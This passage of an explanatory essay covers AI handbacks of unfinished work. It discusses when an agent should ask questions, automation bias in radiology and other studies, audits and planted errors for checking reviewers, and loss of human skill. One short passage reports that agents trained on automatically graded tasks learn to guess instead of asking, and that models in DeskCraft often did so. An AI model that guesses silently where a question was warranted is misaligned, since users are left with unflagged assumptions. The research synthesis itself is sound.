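An agent that lacks one fact can ask for it instead of handing back the whole task. In the lunch example, it could ask which day the colleague meant and then finish scheduling the appointment itself.

Suppose a question costs *k* points for the interruption and the reply lets the agent finish correctly. Asking earns 1 − *k*, so it beats guessing when

1 − *p* > *k* / (1 + *c*)

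If the colleague is equally likely to mean any of the five weekdays, a guess has a 20% chance of being right and, with *c* = 1, earns −0.6 on average. A handback might earn 0.3, and a question with *k* = 0.1 earns 0.9. With these values, the agent should ask whenever a guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

The calculation changes if the user is slow to reply. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra asks questions when the answer could change the outcome, and that in Codex it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before making consequential decisions. In the formula, these are the decisions with a large *c*. The system should report any assumptions it makes in the meantime, because otherwise the user may discover them only when something goes wrong.

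How often an agent asks questions will depend on the users it encounters in training. If nobody is there to answer, as in most automatically graded tasks, asking doesn't raise the agent's score, so it learns to guess. This may be why the models in *DeskCraft* so often guessed instead of asking. A developer can add a simulated user who answers questions, but if the answers are instant and asking carries no penalty, the agent may learn to ask about everything. A realistic simulated user would sometimes take an hour to reply, and each question would lower the agent's score roughly in proportion to how much the interruption burdens a real person.

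## Whether people find the errors in work they are given

Even an honest handback can contain mistakes. The fourth premise is that the person who receives it can find them. The nine silent errors in the running example need a separate remedy because nobody opens the cases they are in.

The main obstacle to finding mistakes in returned work is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it among users of software that supports medical decisions. The review also raises the concern that fluent AI-generated text makes the bias more likely, though the studies it covers did not test this directly.

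### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw each mammogram alongside a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

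| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference to how often radiologists gave the correct rating. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about twice as often as the others, but still gave the wrong one more than half the time.

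*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that these figures don't carry over directly to clinics, because the researchers only simulated an AI. The experiment also compared different mammograms, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly with no suggestion.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people read mammograms with and without a commercial AI system. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read them again with the AI's marks on suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Memory of the first reading probably doesn't explain the fall, since it should have helped them the second time.

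False marks did not cause the same harm. On 14 mammograms without cancer that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Unlike a missing mark, a false mark gives the reader a particular spot to examine and reject. An eye tracker also showed that readers looked slightly less often at the cancers the AI had missed. Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the study used one company's software and that the readers had little experience working with AI.

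The result suggests a risk in handoff notes. The note for the calendar bug lists `repeat.py` as the first file to check. That is useful if the fault is there, but a programmer who trusts the list of open questions may look less carefully at `display.py`, which is marked as finished.

Other studies differ widely on how often people follow wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that radiologists in a Milan study followed deliberately incorrect recommendations in about a third of cases. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in arteries). When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as clear fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers rated 63% as clear with or without the false mark.

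People can also be more suspicious of an AI than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision if that opinion came from an AI rather than a person. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader than with a person (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

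In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomized trial, the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists were misled into adopting its answer in 12 of those 120, or about one time in ten. A system is most likely to be wrong on the cases it returns, so a person who receives only those cases will meet many more errors than these pathologists did.

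### Telling people that the AI was unsure

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested what to tell people about such cases. They used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti, where the task is to decide whether an animal is present. An AI handled the clear photographs and deferred on about 1% of them. The researchers showed 80 of these difficult photographs to each of 198 people, with one of four messages:

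- no message
- a message that the AI had deferred
- the AI's prediction, such as "no animal present"
- both the deferral and the prediction

People did best when they were told that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. They were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% when they were told neither. Bondi and colleagues suspect that knowing about the deferral made people concentrate harder. Showing the prediction reduced accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average, whether or not people also knew about the deferral.

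Showing people the AI's prediction did harm because wrong predictions misled them more than right ones helped. Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the AI got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. People already tended to agree with the AI on the photographs it got right, so they had less to gain on those.

If *p* is the share of predictions that are right, showing them helps on average when

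*p* × 5.1 > (1 − *p*) × 8.7

which means that *p* has to be above 63%. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half. Across all the photographs it deferred, it was right on 57.7%, so by this formula its predictions would still have reduced accuracy, but by less than one point.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern holds for other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise. The 63% figure therefore applies only to this experiment, but a designer can make the same comparison for any partial work.

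### Why radiologists gained nothing from an accurate AI

A larger experiment shows how experts can go wrong even when the AI is better than most of them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays. The radiologists also saw the AI's probability of disease for some cases, the patient's clinical history for some, and both for some. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five specialists.

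The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average. The probabilities improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI had not seen, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist combines two opinions:

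log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × log(AI's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

The AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction changes the odds of disease. Someone who combined the opinions perfectly would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would count only what the AI adds to their own knowledge.

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI puts it at 40%, which is odds of 2 to 3, or six times the average patient's odds of 1 to 9. If the AI had independent evidence, the radiologist should multiply their own odds by six and arrive at 60%. If the AI only responded to the same shadow, its prediction adds nothing and the radiologist should stay at 20%.

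The best fit to the data had *b* = 0.26, *d* = 0.88 and radiologists treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own. With those values, the radiologist in the example moves to 32%, which is too little if the AI has new evidence and too much if it doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues call the low weight "automation neglect", the opposite of automation bias. Radiologists can therefore underuse an AI in general and still abandon a correct judgement because of an uncertain prediction.

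The researchers then calculated that the best way to divide the cases is for the AI to decide some alone and radiologists to decide most of the others alone, with few going to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Even if missing a disease were extremely harmful, radiologists would take part in only 51% of cases, mostly without the AI's help. A perfect reasoner would benefit from seeing the prediction in many more cases.

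The effect was milder in fact-checking. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had members of the public judge whether statements were true, then designed a system in which the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest. They predicted 75.1% accuracy if people saw the AI's assessment of the uncertain statements and 74.8% if they didn't. A second experiment found no significant difference between the two. Showing people the uncertain assessments did no harm here, but it had little benefit.

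### The argument for bare handover

Together, these experiments give good reason to return the original case without the system's work. When a system returns a case, its opinion helps people little and sometimes misleads them, because they give it the wrong weight and can't tell how much of it they already knew. A person who receives only the original case and a notice that the AI was unsure will often do at least as well, and has less to read.

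The argument is strongest for cases like those in these experiments, where the AI gives a verdict and the person can reach their own in seconds or minutes. Checking a verdict that an X-ray is normal requires reading the X-ray, which is the whole task, so a person who checks saves no effort even when the AI is right.

People can check much partial work without deciding how far to trust the AI. A matchmover can place a test object in a shot and see whether it slips. A Lean user can see which goal remains open, and a programmer can rerun the failed test. These checks can reveal errors with a fraction of the effort of starting again.

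In the Serengeti formula, better checks would reduce the 8.7 points that people lose when the AI is wrong. If people noticed most wrong predictions and the loss fell to two points, showing the predictions would help whenever more than 28% of them were right. Starting afresh also takes much longer in some fields than in others. A radiologist given a bare handover loses almost no time, but a matchmover could lose three weeks.

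Still, work can pass a check and be wrong in ways the check doesn't measure. Tracks on a passing bus can have small errors while the camera path is wrong, and Lean can verify a sketch that depends on a false lemma. A designer who wants to follow the argument for bare handover but keep useful work could have the system return the tracks, tests or proved lemmas without its opinion about the answer. For the calendar bug, the agent would return the failed test and the record of the noon experiment, but not its guess about `repeat.py`, unless such guesses are right often enough to save time.

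### Judging the case first

A common remedy for automation bias is to have people form an opinion before they see the AI's, but this doesn't remove the problem. Radiologists in PRAIM formed their own opinion before the safety net could show them a warning.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, then saw an AI's answers with their sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician stayed with the right answer 65% of the time. Every physician answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the study doesn't show how much worse they would have done if they had seen it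 from the start.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then received an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold. Of these switches, 29 were right and 38 were wrong. Time pressure did not make wrong switches more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

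The order in which a doctor and an AI give their opinions may matter less than one might expect. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors can also become more confident without looking again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, when radiology residents changed only their confidence after seeing an AI's output, their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

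Judging first also removes much of the time saving, because the person has to do the task before seeing the work meant to shorten it. Judging a scan takes about half a minute, but doing a long proof or a difficult shot first would defeat the purpose of a handback. A programmer could instead spend two minutes reading the bug report and writing down a likely cause before opening the agent's note. If the two explanations disagree, the programmer knows where to look. None of these studies tested this shorter version.

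### Showing evidence and marking what was checked

Evidence can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether the AI's sources supported its answer. The table shows what physicians did when they and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right:

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
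| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 34.8% | 92.0% |

The second row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign the supportive sources at random. A physician who already leaned towards the AI's answer may have read its sources more generously. But the result fits an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

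Giving people evidence without a conclusion has better support, though the support is indirect. The clinical history that helped Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists included no diagnosis, and it also contained information that the X-ray didn't. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggests training AI tools to focus on information that people aren't already using. People would then be right to treat the AI's contribution as independent of their own. In the lunch example, the system could leave the day blank and include a note that the colleague usually schedules budget lunches on Thursdays.

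None of these experiments tested labels that tell people which parts of a handback the system has verified. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence. In that study, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. They caught 82% of the planted errors that were misspelt numbers and about 77% of those that were numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for which figures counted, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

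A label such as "copied correctly from row 3" would therefore help mostly with errors that people already find. A label such as "nobody has checked whether row 3 is the right kind of figure" would be more useful. Labels should also name the check, as SynthEyes does when it reports the error on held-out trackers, because "verified" could mean anything from a Lean proof to a second look by the same model. Taib and colleagues' results suggest that people search less where the AI has marked nothing, so a handback should list untested parts instead of leaving them unmarked.

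Beck and colleagues also found that people flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the correct value themselves, but raised fewer false alarms too, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. In a handback, the person who finds an error usually has to repair it. One precaution is to let people flag a doubtful part at once and decide later who will fix it.

Several other popular remedies have weak support. Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America that AI systems should show the probability of each output and that users should learn how the system reasons. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists saw probabilities, read about the AI's development and studied 50 examples of its output, but they still combined its predictions badly with their own. Bonuses for accuracy made no clear difference in that experiment or in Beck and colleagues'. The reviewers' attitude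 to AI made more difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment, where people who were sceptical of AI caught more of the planted errors than people who liked it, though they also questioned more correct figures.

### Auditing the cases nobody sees

Even a perfect reviewer of the 100 returned cases would find none of the nine silent errors. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* describes the same problem in eye screening, where ophthalmologists never see the images that the AI clears and so can't catch a disease it misses. A more cautious threshold caught some of the missed cases of diabetic eye disease with little extra reviewing, but it caught few of the missed cases of macular degeneration despite much more reviewing.

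The direct remedy is an audit, in which people check a random sample of finished cases. If 1% of finished cases are wrong, each randomly chosen case has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that *n* checks find no error is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to be 5% or less:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The audit therefore needs 299 checks. Rarer errors need larger audits, and dividing 3 by the error rate gives a good approximation:

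| Finished cases that are wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The calculation assumes a steady stream of cases. For a single batch of 900 with exactly nine errors, 254 checks are enough, because they cover more than a quarter of the batch. That is still two and a half times as many cases as the system returned, and the audit would find only two or three of the nine errors on average.

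An organization could spread the work by checking 30 finished cases from each batch. It would reach 300 checks after ten batches, and by then the system would have made about 90 silent errors. An audit of this size can reveal a problem, but it measures the error rate poorly. Estimating a 1% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 checks.

Auditors can find errors with fewer checks if they start with the less certain cases. In the earlier breakdown of 1,000 cases, 600 of the 900 finished ones had a 0.5% chance of error and the other 300 had a 2% chance. An auditor who samples only from the 300 needs 149 checks for a 95% chance of finding an error. But this audit would miss confident mistakes, like the 30 hard cases that the overconfident system treated as easy, so some checks should remain random.

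These figures assume that auditors recognize every error they see. If they detect 71% of errors, as Taib and colleagues' readers did when they looked unaided for cancers the AI had missed, the audit needs 421 checks instead of 299. If they detect only 39%, as the readers did when they could see the AI's marks, it needs 767. Auditors should therefore judge each case before they see the system's result. This takes longer than approving a finished answer, but the audit needs fewer cases.

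Organizations also have to repeat audits, because accuracy can change. Hall quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced radiologists may overlook a change after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

A reviewer who reports no errors may have received perfect work or may have missed every error. An organization can find out which by planting errors in the work and counting how many the reviewer catches.

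Suppose a manager plants 20 errors among the cases in an audit, and the reviewer finds 14 of them, or 70%, along with seven real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were probably about ten, and the reviewer missed about three. With only 20 planted errors, the reviewer's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, which implies between eight and 15 real errors.

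The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to catch than the real ones. Suppose the manager plants misspelt numbers, which Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of the time, but the ten real errors break the rules for which figures count. If the reviewer catches about three of the ten, the manager divides three by 0.82 and concludes that there were about four. Planted errors should therefore resemble mistakes that earlier audits have found in the system's work.

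Some should also be errors the reviewer does not expect. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted an image of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and 83% of the radiologists missed it. A programmer who concentrates on one failing test may overlook an equally obvious fault elsewhere.

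British breast-screening readers already take tests with known answers in the PERFORMS scheme. According to AuntMinnie, Yan Chen and colleagues used its test sets to compare a commercial AI with human readers, and suggest the scheme as a model for checking AI systems regularly. The test sets contain far more cancers than ordinary screening, so readers may search them more carefully than a normal day's scans. Organizations could avoid this difference by planting errors in everyday work, but they would have to use copies of old cases or remove every planted error before anyone acted on the result.

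## What happens to human skill when only the hard cases come back

The fifth premise is that people keep the skill to finish the cases the system returns, even though they no longer practise on the rest. Planted errors can show how good reviewers are today, but their skill may change over five years if a system takes over nine cases in ten.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic argument for doubting this. She wrote about industrial plants that ran automatically and left human operators to take over when something went wrong. Her argument has four steps:

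1. Skill needs practice.
2. Automation takes over the routine work that used to provide the practice.
3. The work left for people is harder than average.
4. People therefore face the hardest work when they are least prepared for it.

### How well each step holds

An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing back and forth. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has only watched the controls for a long time may perform like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections. Knowledge also fades when it isn't used. People build this knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked, so classroom lessons can't replace practice.

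Some skills are safe to lose. In a letter about doctors who use AI, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish harmful skill loss from "skill reallocation", where people practise one part of a task less because a tool does it reliably, and pay more attention to the other parts. The fifth premise covers only the skills people need for returned cases. A matchmover can forget how to line up two cameras by hand if the software always returns tracks that an artist can repair.

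The second step is weaker when the system returns many cases, because finishing them is also practice. Bainbridge made this exception for operators who deal with alarms throughout the day. Staff who receive 100 of every 1,000 cases are in a similar position. If a better system finished 99% of cases, they would receive only ten. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need people to step in, may require the most spending on training.

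The third step assumes that cases that are hard for the system are also hard for people. The appointment system returns the lunch email because it can't determine the day, but the user may know it immediately. A tracking shot full of smoke and moving crowds fits the argument better because it is hard for both the software and the artist.

Specialists might also improve by seeing more hard cases, which would undermine the fourth step. Whether they see more depends on staffing. Suppose ten people used to share the 1,000 cases equally, so each handled 90 easy cases and ten hard ones. If all ten stay, each still gets ten hard cases but no easy ones. If one person takes all 100 returned cases, that person gets ten times as much practice on hard cases, but the other nine get none. To improve, the specialist also has to find out which decisions were right, and a radiologist may wait two years to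 learn about a missed cancer.

Beginners often learn on easy cases, so giving specialists only the hard ones also makes the specialists harder to replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had done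 more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, the rate in 648 examinations without AI was 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it.

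Other changes could explain at least part of the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so both the patients and the workload may have changed. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier rates had been unusually high by chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the two periods fell in different seasons.

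The results with the AI switched on also make loss of skill less convincing as the only explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, below the original 28.4%, although the difference could be chance. If doctors had lost only unaided skill, one might expect the AI to make up for it. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). In their reply to several letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as a source of hypotheses that better trials should test.

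A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
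| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain. But three of the seven, all with low detection rates from the start, did few examinations in the last phase, and the gain almost disappears once the analysis allows for differences between doctors. The inexperienced doctors also got more ordinary experience over these two years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 looks unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

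Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that people may search less carefully while they are used to having help, then recover after it ends. This would still be a problem for an organization whose staff use AI every day and must suddenly do without it.

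The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a longer study by Okumura and colleagues. Over three years and more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies at one centre, unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, while weaker ones did not. The research team included developers of the AI system. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in that study found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the AI as with it. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths. If so, the overall detection rate is a poor measure of skill at finding the growths that matter most.

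None of these studies tested what happens when a system removes the easy cases, because the doctors still examined every patient. A 2018 study of accountants by Rinta-Kahila is a closer match. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that the accountants had used a non-AI automated accounting system for more than a decade and, when they lost it, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They had not been practising those tasks at all, so the result applies more to a system that handles nearly every case than to one that returns a tenth of them.

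### Programmers learning a new library

Beginners who use AI may fail to develop a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with programmers learning Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. According to Anthropic, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio. The researchers randomly chose who could use an AI assistant. Everyone had 35 minutes to write two features, then took a quiz without AI.

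The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, which is the skill a programmer needs when an agent returns an unfinished branch. The participants without AI made more errors while working, and Shen and Tamkin suspect they learned by fixing those errors.

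Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| How participants used AI | People | Minutes on the task | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
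| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix the errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The groups are tiny and participants chose their own methods, so better programmers may have asked better questions. Still, the results qualify the objection that repairing machine work is practice. The people who had AI do the debugging were the slowest and scored the lowest, while those who asked only about concepts ran into many errors and fixed them on their own. A programmer who receives the calendar bug and passes the failed test to another agent probably gets little practice from it.

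*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger experiment on arithmetic. Participants worked on 11 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. Among the 585 people analysed, those who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the control group. Within the AI group, people who had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The people who had asked for answers also skipped more problems than the control group (13% against 7%), which is worrying for handbacks because hard cases often require persistence. However, participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, so employees might try harder.

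Same-day tests can't show how much skill people lose over a career. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) covered a longer period and found that students who got earlier access to AI help with proofs did better on homework, but no better or worse on a later exam without AI. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

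*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, who described learning new skills with AI and taking on work that had been beyond them. They may be right about the range of their work, but people are poor judges of their own performance with AI. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

### Radiology trainees

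Radiologists call the failure to develop a skill in the first place "never-skilling". *Radiology training faces an AI skills shift* warns that trainees who rely on AI early may not learn to search an image systematically, and may accept its errors as facts. The warning is plausible, but most of the experiments on trainees test AI as a teacher or measure how well people work while using it.

AI does fairly well as a teacher. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial with 12 residents who were learning to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with computer assistance scored 52 on average, those with an expert teacher 54, and those who studied alone 38. Another trial, *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, found that first-year residents who used AI and then discussed the material with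 teachers had the highest short-term scores. But a system that returns unfinished work selects cases because it could not complete them, not for what a trainee needs to learn, as a teacher can.

Savardi (2025) noted a substantial lack of quantitative studies on whether AI makes radiology residents better or worse, and ran a pilot study. According to Human-AI Coevolution, a website that lists such research, residents with AI support made smaller errors in scoring the severity of disease and agreed with one another more. These results describe performance with the AI, so they don't test the fifth premise. A study that did would follow trainees who see only the scans that an AI could not clear and compare them with trainees who see the full mix.

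### What the form of a handback might teach

Nobody appears to have tested whether people keep more skill when they receive visible, editable steps than when they receive a finished answer or a bare refusal. In the nearest experiment, reported in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022), people judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each nutrition concept came up three times, first without help, then with help from a simulated AI, and then again to test learning.

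| What people received | Better decisions with the help | Learned from it |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation with an explanation | Yes | No |
| The same, after making their own choice | Yes | No |
| An explanation without a recommendation | Yes | Yes |

An explanation might be that avocados are a significant source of fat. People who were also told which meal to choose could ignore the explanation. Those who received only the explanation had to look for the avocado and work out the answer themselves. Gajos and Mamykina repeated this third experiment with 300 new participants and got the same result. They also cite navigation research in which people who saw only their position on a map learned more about the area than people who also saw arrows, and found their way just as well.

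Handing back a problem with the last inference left to the person is like giving an explanation without a recommendation. If the agent returns the calendar bug with only the failed test and the record of the noon experiment, the programmer still has to work out the cause. A finished fix removes that step. Returning the bug with no findings makes the programmer rediscover everything, which may teach more but takes longer.

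People remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning, so Bainbridge wondered how much operators would learn from a computer display that made everything obvious. People might likewise learn little from a very clear handback. Editing tools could also let them repair a result without understanding it, for example by moving a camera until a digital dinosaur stops slipping.

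The nutrition task took moments and its simulated AI was always right, so it can't settle the question for bugs or proofs. A proper test would randomly assign developers to receive finished fixes, handbacks or bare handovers for the same returned bugs over several months, then have them fix new bugs without AI. Until someone does this, the claim that handbacks preserve skill is only a reasonable guess.

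### Returning 45 easy cases

The most direct remedy is for the system to leave some easy cases to people. Suppose it returns a random 5%, or 45, of the 900 cases it could have finished. Staff then receive 145 cases instead of 100, and coverage falls from 90% to 85.5%. If a hard case takes 20 minutes and an easy one takes five, the staff's work rises by 11%, from 2,000 minutes to 2,225.

The same calculation for other shares gives:

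| Easy cases returned | Number per 1,000 cases | Extra work | Easy cases per person in a team of ten | Chance that at least one contains a silent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 2% | 0.9 | 9% |
| 5% | 45 | 11% | 4.5 | 36% |
| 20% | 180 | 45% | 18 | 84% |

Each person used to handle 90 easy cases, so even the 20% share restores only a fifth of the former practice. Nobody knows how much practice is enough. The last column shows that the remedy adds less work than it seems to, because an organization that already audits finished cases can use the same cases for practice. Seven batches at 5% provide 315 checks, slightly more than the 299 needed for a 95% chance of including at least one error.

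The 45 cases should arrive without the system's work so that they serve both purposes. The system withholds its own answer until the person has finished, then reveals it to give the feedback that Bainbridge considered essential. If the two answers differ, a colleague can decide between them. Without this review, errors could increase, because people may be worse than the system at easy cases. If people get 2% wrong and the system gets 1% wrong, the 45 cases would contain about 0.9 errors instead of 0.45.

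The label "the system was unsure" would be false for a routine check, and "practice case" might encourage staff to take less care. One honest alternative is to tell them that every case they receive is either a routine check or one the system could not finish.

In breast screening, the extra work could be small. If radiologists in the PRAIM study had read only 5% of the AI group's scans tagged as normal, this would have taken about 168 hours in total, or 85 minutes for each of the 119 radiologists. They would have kept seeing normal scans, which addresses Nash and colleagues' worry. But those scans would probably have included only one cancer, so reading them would have given radiologists almost no practice at finding the cancers that the AI misses.

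### Working without the system

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Van de Sande and colleagues likewise recommend that doctors have periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. In the Polish study, however, doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, and detection fell in those examinations. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it. Such work may also need feedback, or longer periods without help.

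Working without AI can also harm the people the work serves. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, doctors would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients for every 100 colonoscopies they did without it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies also found a benefit in ordinary use. Other observational studies found none, so the harm may be smaller.

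Simulation avoids this harm. Radiologists can read old scans with known outcomes, and programmers can fix old bugs without seeing the original repair. Simulators can also present rare events that a person might otherwise not see for years. But Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

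Staff may not want to practice working without AI. Programmers today seem reluctant, since some refused to join METR's later trial because they might have to work without it. Operators of earlier automation sometimes preferred manual work, and Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual. A small obstacle to using AI may be easier to introduce than a ban. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for less help when the researchers made asking more burdensome. People who asked for none improved substantially, although they may already have differed from the others.

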